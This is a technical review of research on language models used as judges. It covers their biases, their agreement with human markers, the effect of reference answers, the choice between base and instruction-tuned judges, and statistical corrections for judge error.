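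In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak and colleagues found that tuned models often show stronger biases than their base versions. The newer study confirms that tuning can have large effects. One of its tests measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows logically. For invalid arguments, the bias score rose after tuning from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo-7B and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5-11B. For valid arguments, it rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo.

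To test whether the tuning data caused these differences, Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each pairing. They measured 32 biases in every tuned model. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on the same two datasets supported this result.

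Pretraining therefore seems to influence which biases a model develops, while tuning makes many of them visible. The base models' near-zero scores may reflect random answers rather than sound reasoning. Itzhak and colleagues also tuned OLMo and T5 with LoRA, which may preserve more of the base model's tendencies than full fine-tuning does. Anchoring is also a different task from comparing two answers, so a judge's preference for long answers may have another origin.

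### Reward models built on base and tuned versions

A reward model is also a judge, and a developer can build one from either a base or an instruction-tuned language model. Zhou and colleagues tested reward models built on base Llama 3.1 8B and on its instruction-tuned version, though they didn't compare the two directly. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that each bias overturned. Concreteness bias is a preference for answers with specific figures and technical terms.

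| Starting model | Length | Formatting | Concreteness | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.8 | 38.4 | 38.2 | 26.6 |
| Tuned | 38.2 | 35.2 | 18.9 | 23.3 |

The reward model built on the tuned version was much less sensitive to concreteness. Instruction tuning before reward training made little measurable difference to the length and formatting biases in this pair. Those differences are small enough to be chance, since each figure is based on about 250 correct verdicts.

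That leaves pretraining and reward training as possible sources. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models acquire length, position and formatting biases in pretraining, but their experiments don't test this. Both reward models learned from human or machine preferences after pretraining, and those preferences may favour long, formatted answers.

### Biases tested only in tuned judges

Score concentration is the judging tendency with the clearest evidence of growth during tuning, from Sato and colleagues' matched pairs. The evidence on position bias is much weaker. Soumik, Zhou and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues (in their swapping test) all used tuned judges, so their results don't show what tuning changed. The same is true of the experiments on authorship labels and shared mistakes, and of the tests of length, formatting and tone in prompted judges.

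Base judges could have any of these biases. Pretraining text contains many lists, rankings and reviews, and a base model may have learned from them that the better option tends to come first or that good answers are long. It could also be more sensitive than a tuned model to the worked examples in its prompt. If both examples end with "A", for instance, it may continue the pattern by answering "A".

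Researchers could test a judge for bias and trace its source by giving the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model the same examples, with the correct verdicts balanced between "A" and "B". They would then swap the answers, pad them or add formatting, and measure how much the probabilities of the two letters change. They should also include pairs with a clear winner, to detect guessing.

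## Judging answers to factual questions

Suppose a judge is grading "Sydney" as an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" If its prompt includes the reference answer, Canberra, the judge only has to compare the two names. Without the reference, it has to recall the capital. A judge that would have answered Sydney will probably accept the answer, and might accept it even when the prompt includes Canberra as the reference.

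### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest check on a judge is how often its verdicts match people's, but a judge that never reads the answers can still score well. Suppose 90% of the answers are right and the judge says "right" at random 90% of the time. It will be correct on 82% of them. Researchers therefore correct for chance with the formula behind Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The random judge scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

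Two common versions of this measure, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, calculate chance agreement differently. Suppose people mark 60% of answers correct, a judge marks 80% correct, and they agree on 80% of the answers. Kappa uses each rater's own rate, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 and kappa is 0.55. Pi uses the average rate for both, so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and pi is 0.52. Pi is lower because it treats the judge's leniency as disagreement, whereas kappa accounts for the leniency when calculating chance agreement.

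Thakur and colleagues prefer pi for this reason, although the formula they give for pi in their metrics appendix is actually for kappa. The two measures are close unless a judge is much more lenient or much stricter than people.

### Marking with a reference

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues tested eleven tuned language models and two string-matching rules, exact match and "contains", as judges. The judges marked nine models' answers to the same 400 TriviaQA questions. These models were GPT-4 Turbo and four matched pairs of base and tuned models. Each prompt gave the judging model the question, the reference answers and the answer to mark, and asked for one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Human markers agreed almost perfectly, with an average pi of 0.96 between individual markers and the majority verdict.

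The table shows each judge's pi and how many percentage points its marks were from people's. The range covers the nine models the judges marked. The pi values in the last three rows are averages over samples of 300 questions.

| Judge | Scott's pi | Judge's mark minus people's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | +1.0 to +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | −0.5 to +8.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −4.3 to +2.5 |
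| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | −2.5 to +14.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | +2.0 to +7.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.69 | +5.3 to +18.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | +4.8 to +18.3 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | −8.5 to +10.5 |
| Contains | 0.64 | −21.5 to −10.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | +5.8 to +26.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.47 | +6.3 to +24.5 |
| Exact match | 0.47 | −56.3 to −12.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | −15.5 to +17.3 |

Larger judges usually agreed better with people, but Llama-2 13B did better than Llama-2 70B, and the newer Llama-3.1 8B did better than both. Thakur and colleagues write that even the best judges' scores differed from people's by up to 5 points. In their published scores, however, the two best Llama judges each gave tuned Llama-2 13B about 8 points more than people did.

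A judge can give inaccurate marks and still rank models well if its errors are similar for every model. "Contains" marked all nine models at least 10 points too low, but it ranked them in the same order as people did, except for swapping two adjacent models. Thakur and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.98 for the lenient Mistral 7B, though the scores in their table give about 0.93.

However, a lenient judge can hide the recall gap. If it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the difference between two models' scores shrinks to 1 − f times its true size. Human judges scored base Llama-2 13B 16 points higher than its tuned version. Llama-3 8B, used as a judge, scored the base model only half a point higher, because it accepted a larger share of the tuned model's wrong answers than of the base model's. An evaluator relying on this judge would have concluded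 that tuning left the model's recall unchanged.

The strongest judges rarely missed a wrong name, but they missed most answers that were too vague. Thakur and colleagues sorted the errors in answers from base Llama-2 7B by type. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. Llama-3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" left out three of the regnal numbers. This answer is wrong under the marking guidelines, but another evaluator might reasonably accept it.

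Some weaker judges rejected answers copied word for word from the references, and Llama-2 70B accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". More detailed guidelines in the prompt helped only the three best judges and made the others less accurate. A lack of factual knowledge can't explain these failures, since the right answer was in the prompt.

Current judges can be far more accurate. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged answers to questions about solar cells using reference answers, and its verdicts agreed with the known truth at a kappa of 0.98.

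### Marking without a reference

Judges do worse without a reference answer, especially on questions they can't answer themselves. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025) with 1,200 answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. People marked the answers, and so did five models. The same models had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from the ones it got wrong. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between each judge and people when the judge marked one answer at a time.

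| Judge | No reference, judge had been right | No reference, judge had been wrong | Human reference, judge had been right | Human reference, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

For every judge except Yi, agreement without a reference was much lower on the questions that the judge had answered incorrectly. Those questions were probably harder, so the judge's lack of knowledge may not be the only cause. But agreement mostly did not stay low when the judge had a reference, which suggests that the answers were not simply harder to mark. With human references, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 over all the questions, higher than GPT-4o's 0.48 without them.

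The reference has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues also let judges write their own references. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers this way, its verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on those it couldn't. References that people had deliberately made wrong were worse than none, with a kappa of 0.21 against 0.46 on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 model-written references in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

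*Competence, Not Accuracy*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), offers a simple model of marking without a reference. The judge works out its own answer and accepts the one it is marking only if the two match. Let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and ρ the chance that its answer matches a wrong one it is marking. The judge then accepts a share c of right answers and a share ρ of wrong ones, and its AUROC, which measures how well its verdicts separate the two, is

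½ × (1 + c − ρ).

If the judge's wrong answers never match the wrong answers it is marking, ρ is 0, and a judge that answers 60% of the questions correctly has an AUROC of 0.80. Shared mistakes raise ρ and lower the AUROC, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour models that make the same errors as they do.

Chen, Wei and colleagues treated this value as a ceiling and tested it on factual questions. Claude Sonnet answered 56.7% correctly, which gives a ceiling of 0.78, and its measured AUROC was 0.74. Claude Haiku answered 63.3% correctly, which gives a ceiling of 0.82, but its measured AUROC was only 0.63. These AUROCs are based only on comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question. When the researchers pooled all the questions, Sonnet's AUROC rose to 0.86, because right answers come mostly from easy questions and a judge can give high scores to answers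 to easy questions without assessing them.

A judge's knowledge seems to limit how well it can mark, but not to guarantee good marking. The clearest evidence is from research mathematics, where Sonnet answered only 27% of five-choice questions correctly and marked at chance level. The link is weaker for factual questions, where four other judges could answer between 33% and 80% of the questions but their pooled AUROCs ranged only from 0.67 to 0.80.

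Han and colleagues studied questions that a judge could hardly answer from memory, such as the median efficiency of a type of solar cell across many published experiments. The judges marked 4,530 answers from six systems, all of which used Qwen3-14B to write them. The table gives kappa under three conditions.

| Judge | Reference | Retrieved passages, no reference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
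| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Retrieved passages hardly helped Opus, since up to eight passages can't establish a statistic drawn from hundreds of experiments. Without passages or references, both Qwen judges gave their highest marks to the system that answered from memory, which was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers. It had written those answers itself, so it may have been repeating its own mistakes.

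Judges that make these errors are usually too lenient. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that judges gave too much credit to wrong answers in three languages. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and a check against human marks showed that the changes were generally improvements.

A reference can also make up for a judge's small size. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judges with an exam's marking scheme gave the same scores as the most expensive judges, and that the official answer was by far the most useful part of the scheme. The paper says that without the scheme "grading turns back into answering"; scores rose and judges disagreed more.

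References are less useful when many different answers would be acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), judges checked news summaries for errors. Judges given a correct reference summary but not the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 they had with neither, where chance is 0.5.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

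A judge given a reference answer can still grade from its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. The test used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA and the science dataset SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, whose answers can change over time.

For each question, the researchers replaced the reference answer in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, so the footballer Gianluigi Buffon might become Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers then wrote one sentence giving the original answer and another giving the swapped one, and asked each judge to mark both sentences against both references. A judge that follows its reference should accept whichever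 sentence matches it.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each of the thirteen judges lost when the swapped reference replaced the original.

| Judge | Natural Questions, random | Natural Questions, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 4.1 | 48.0 | 9.2 |
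| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 3.5 | 41.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.4 | 3.2 | 49.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 3.4 | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 14.6 | 1.9 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that all judges lost substantial accuracy, but GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. Larger judges often lost more than smaller ones in the same family.

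The judges failed in different ways. With random swaps on Natural Questions, GPT-4o rejected most answers whether or not they matched the swapped reference. It accepted only 27% of the matching answers and correctly rejected 92% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 75% of the matching answers but also 35% of the true ones.

Rejecting an absurd reference isn't always a fault. One swap gave Bing Russell, an actor, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and an evaluator might prefer a judge that rejected it. The plausible swaps are more like real references that are out of date or wrong, and they harmed the judges' performance much less.

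Judges seem to override a reference most often when they are confident of the answer. Losses were larger on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, and larger when the swapped name belonged to a famous person than to an obscure one. But a famous name may also make the reference more obviously wrong, so the second result doesn't measure the judge's confidence alone.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table shows the points of accuracy lost with each.

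| Prompt | Natural Questions, random | Natural Questions, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples of swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over reasoned verdicts | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

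No prompt removed the problem. A direct instruction helped most with random swaps, and reasoning helped most with plausible ones. On Natural Questions and SciQ, reasoning worsened the results for random swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

In these experiments, the reference was wrong and the judge's own answer was right. Evaluators are more likely to have a correct reference and a mistaken judge, a case that one of Lee and colleagues' tests covers. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. Accuracy barely changed, and they describe the marking as reliable. The judges must therefore also have followed the original references, which contradicted their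 own answers. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) likewise found that models marked accurately with a reference even when they had first answered the question wrongly.

### Whether lost recall makes a worse judge

Tuned models might be worse judges of fact than their base versions if they recall fewer facts and judges mark badly when they don't know the answer. This is plausible when the judge has no reference answer. Khalil and Mourad found that gemma-3-27b's accuracy on areas was 0.88 before tuning and 0.58 after. Chen, Wei and colleagues' formula gives AUROC ceilings of 0.94 and 0.79 for these accuracies, assuming the judge's mistakes never match the ones it is marking. For gemma-2-27b, whose recall fell from 0.72 to 0.64, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.82.

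Those differences in recall probably overstate the harm to judging, because a judge sees a proposed answer and may recognise a fact that it can't produce. Tuned models in Sok and colleagues' tests often completed an answer correctly after seeing its first token. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests, Haiku's AUROC on graduate-level science questions was 0.79, above its predicted ceiling of 0.69. They suggest that seeing a candidate answer may have helped it, though their figure for that test also mixes easy and hard questions. A base model might also follow the marking instructions less reliably and so lose the benefit of its better recall.

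The closest studies don't measure recall and marking under the same conditions in both versions of a model. Thakur and colleagues measured recall in four matched pairs, but used only the tuned versions as judges. Khalil and Mourad used both versions of gemma-3-27b to check facts, but gave them different candidate answers and prompts. A direct test would ask both versions the same questions, then have them mark the same right and wrong answers. If the tuned version marks less accurately because it has lost recall, it should do worse mainly on the questions that only the base version can answer, and should catch up once it has a reference answer.

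When a judge is given a reference answer, its own recall of facts is a poor guide to how well it marks. Tuned Llama-2 7B and 13B answered almost the same share of Thakur and colleagues' questions correctly, 56.0% and 56.5%, but their agreement with human markers, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.47 and 0.74. Losing a fact during tuning could even help a judge follow the reference, because judges overrule references less often on facts they are less likely to know well. But this would only help if the tuned model were unsure of the fact, and tuned models are often confident in their wrong answers.

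## Choosing an evaluator and correcting its results

A base model often recalls more facts than its instruction-tuned version, but the tuned version usually follows grading instructions better, so the choice between them depends on the task. People running an evaluation should define the verdict they need, then test several models against human labels before choosing one. They also need human labels afterwards to correct the chosen model's results.

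### Defining the verdict and collecting references

"Is this a good answer?" is a poor question for a judge because two careful people could answer it differently. "Does the answer give the lake's area to within 5%?" is much better, and a short program can check this without a judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only when there are too many texts to mark by hand and people would largely agree on the marks.

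Some qualities are hard to describe in a rubric. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared written criteria with models trained directly on people's choices, such as which stories readers voted for. In creative writing, humour and peer review, the criteria could express only 61% to 85% of the preferences. For tasks like these, showing the judge examples of past choices may help more than lengthening the rubric.

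A judge's final verdict may also combine several smaller decisions. If a judge makes five independent decisions about each answer and gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), people therefore checked the final labels that the results were based on instead of the judge's separate decisions.

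If the questions have known answers, whoever runs the evaluation should collect them before comparing judges. Krumdick and colleagues found that good reference answers help even small judges but wrong ones are worse than none, so someone should check at least a sample of the answers.

### Which version to try for each job

The table shows which version the evidence favours for each job.

| Job | Version favoured | Strength of evidence | Main evidence |
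|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Base | Moderate | The base model recalled more areas in all four of Khalil and Mourad's pairs, by 5 to 40 points, but tuned models did better on lists in ListQA |
| Estimating confidence | Base | Strong for short answers | Several studies with different measures found that tuned models were more overconfident |
| Marking against a reference | Tuned | Weak | The best tuned judges agree closely with people, but the main studies tested no base judges |
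| Rating open-ended text | Tuned | Moderate | Tuned judges agreed better with people in 65 of Sato and colleagues' 76 comparisons, but the base judges had no examples |
| Comparing pairs | Tuned | Weak | Chen and colleagues ran base judges on pairs, but measured their self-preference and not their overall accuracy |

A tuned model is the sensible first candidate for all three judging jobs because it needs less preparation. For two of the jobs, however, the evidence is weak because nobody has made the right comparison, and a base model might do as well. A base model can also help with tasks such as proposing reference answers for people to check or correcting a tuned model's confidence.

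### Which developers publish base models

Several current model families include published base versions, but often only in some sizes. DeepSeek, for example, offers both V4-Flash-Base and the tuned V4-Flash for download. According to the model card, the base model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Running it as a judge therefore takes far more memory than running the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in most of the matched comparisons.

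Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family ranges from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, but according to the newsletter Interconnects, only some sizes came with base models. In November, Raschka added ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base to a list of model designs (*LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, 2026). The entry for another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lists no base version, so anyone considering it would have to check the developer's download page for one. Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's Olmo remain convenient choices because researchers have already compared their base and tuned versions.

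### Labelling a sample by hand

Next, people should label a random sample of 100 to 200 of the outputs that the judge will mark. The sample should include outputs from every model in the comparison. When several models answer the same questions, Arawjo advises labelling all the models' answers to each sampled question. Two people should label at least some of the same items, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people who disagree with each other.

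A sample of this size can rule out bad judges but can't show which of two good ones is better. Suppose two candidates give different verdicts on 15 of 150 answers, and the first is right on ten of those. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. It would then be reasonable to choose the cheaper one.

The labels used to adjust prompts and choose a judge shouldn't also be used to correct its results. The winning judge and prompt will have done well on those items partly by luck, so their measured error rates will be too low. Arawjo warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt has this effect. With 200 labels, a researcher might use 80 to choose the judge and keep 120 for the correction. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model under comparison, and his software reports no corrected statistics with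 fewer than 15.

Choosing which items people rate can use their time more efficiently than random sampling. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), the judge rates every item and people rate only some, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. The final estimate then has to weight the items to correct for the uneven sampling.

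### Prompting and screening the candidates

Someone choosing a judge needs the most accurate one, so each candidate should get the prompt that suits it. A base model should get graded examples to continue, and a tuned model should get a rubric in the chat format. Researchers give both the same prompt because they want to find out what tuning changed.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, show how to narrow a long list of models without running them all on full datasets. They started with 37 tuned models and five kinds of prompt, and kept the 30 models that put their verdicts in a simple structured format at least 90% of the time. They then tested verdicts on about 30 items from each of eight datasets, and ran only the best 12 models, with three of the prompts, on the full datasets. The best prompt depended on the model, so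 testing every model with one prompt could have eliminated good judges.

A format test can also eliminate good judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and added stray spaces, so Biskupski and Kleber made their software accept these errors and kept the model as a judge. Base models would often fail such a test too. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model avoids the problem.

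An evaluator who has to average repeated scores instead can make fewer calls by dividing them unevenly among the texts. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that makes a few calls for every text, then uses the rest on the texts whose scores vary most. In the paper's tests, this matched the worst-case accuracy of the best practical alternatives with almost half as many calls.

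### Comparing the candidates' errors

A judge can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the errors it is meant to find. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find wrong labels in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A panel of models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of the pairs, while one person agreed on 86.9%. But the panel found only 11% of the wrong labels, while the person found 47%. Since 5.5% of the labels were wrong, a judge that approved every pair would have been right about 94.5% of the time.

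Anyone choosing a judge needs two rates for each candidate: the share of right answers it passes, a, and the share of wrong answers it passes, b. The difference a − b is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) ÷ 2 and gives the same ranking.

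Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right. One judge passes every answer, and a second passes 85% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. The first judge has higher accuracy (90% vs. 85%) and a higher F1 score (0.95 vs. 0.91), but it could never show that one model is better than another because it passes every answer. Its Youden's J is 0, while the second judge's is 0.70.

If a judge has the same a and b for two models, the measured gap between their pass rates is J times the true gap. With a J of 0.6, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6.

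Anyone choosing a judge to score answers on a scale should compare how well each candidate's scores correlate with human scores and check whether they cluster around a few values. For pairwise comparisons, it helps to count how often the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Testing each judge on padded or reformatted copies of a few answers will expose the most common biases.

Repeatability is a much weaker test of a judge than agreement with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two instruction-tuned judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers three times each from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average scores of nine human annotators was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain these low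 correlations, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high.

All of Tiwari's answers came from GPT-2, a very small model, so the same judges might do better on answers from current models. Repeating a prompt mainly measures the randomness in sampling, and a judge can make the same mistake every time.

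### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Even a good judge usually reports the wrong pass rate, and its error rates can be used to correct this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge passes aθ of all answers correctly and b(1 − θ) by mistake. Its expected pass rate is therefore

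p = aθ + b(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − b) ÷ (a − b).

If a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its overall pass rate is 66%, then the share of answers that are actually right is (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60. As a check, in every 100 answers the judge passes 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 66.

This judge overestimates the accuracy of weak models and underestimates that of strong ones. It would report 30% for a model that was always wrong and 90% for one that was always right. Its two kinds of error cancel only when the true accuracy is 75%.

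The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because a and b are estimates too. For n judged answers, of which people have labelled separate samples of m₁ right and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + θ² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₁ + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b) ÷ m₀] ÷ (a − b)².

The first term comes from the limited number of test answers, and the other two come from the limited number of labels. Dividing by (a − b)² makes the uncertainty grow quickly as the judge gets worse.

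With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval for the example runs from about 50% to 70%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 63% to 69%, a much narrower range that doesn't include the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example, the same judge passes only 30% of the answers, which implies that no answers are correct. At a pass rate of 66%, an interval that narrow requires about 560 labels under their variance formula, even with an unlimited number of judged answers.

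### When human labels alone are better

Evaluators could instead skip the judge, have people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the model under test, and report that result. If 60% are right, the interval is about 53% to 67%, which is narrower than the judge's corrected interval. The judge's verdicts are so noisy that 1,000 of them don't make up for the uncertainty in its error rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate to be worth using, even with unlimited test answers. At 90% accuracy, it beats human labels alone when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini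 met it.

The choice isn't only between the two methods, because an evaluator can combine the human labels with the judge's verdicts. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The tuned version, PPI++, can be written as follows, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

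Suppose people pass 58% of the labelled answers, the judge passes 64% of the same answers, and it passes 66% of all the answers. The labelled sample seems to have been slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate should be a little above 58%. The weight λ controls how much to adjust. It is close to 0 for a useless judge, so the method then relies on the human labels. In this example, the best λ is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 59.3%.

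Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that the combination is worth:

effective labels = labels ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ all answers)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the example judge, ρ² is about 0.39, so 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts are worth about 290 labels. The interval shrinks to roughly 54% to 66%. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using.

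A judge's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with people's. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected scores became more likely to find false differences as agreement rose, probably because a more consistent judge adds less noise, which makes a small bias towards one model's answers easier to mistake for a real difference. For ratings on a short scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, however, the risk fell as kappa rose, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false positives about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%.

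PPI++ needs labeled answers from the model under test. Suppose an evaluator instead reuses labeled answers from an older model that was right 75% of the time, and the new model is right 50% of the time. The judge passes 75% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 0.75 + 0.60 − 0.75 = 60%, which is 10 points too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives the right answer, (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 50%, if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

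### How a shared correction can reverse a ranking

Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct its results for another requires fewer labels, but the rates often differ between models. For example, a judge might pass 90% of right answers from both models A and B, but pass a larger share of wrong answers from B, say half, because B writes more convincingly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
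| True share of right answers | 60% | 55% |
| Share of wrong answers the judge passes | 30% | 50% |
| Reported pass rate | 66% | 72% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 70% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 60% | 55% |

B's true pass rate is 5 points lower than A's, but the judge's verdicts put it 6 points higher. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates on A increases this false lead to 10 points. A shared correction subtracts one number from every pass rate and divides every result by another, so it widens the gaps and can never repair a wrong ranking.

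Fiedler found this in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was more accurate by 0.048. The table shows the differences the methods estimated with two judges, where a negative number means the method wrongly rated Qwen as more accurate.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.115 |
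| Shared correction | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +0.149 | +0.137 |

The 95% intervals for both shared corrections lay entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently reported the wrong winner. The intervals for the separate corrections were more than 0.9 wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead about threefold.

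Comparing the judges' J values across models would have shown that a shared correction was risky. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Gemma 4 31B had values of 0.53 and 0.18, respectively. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the values, before relying on a shared correction.

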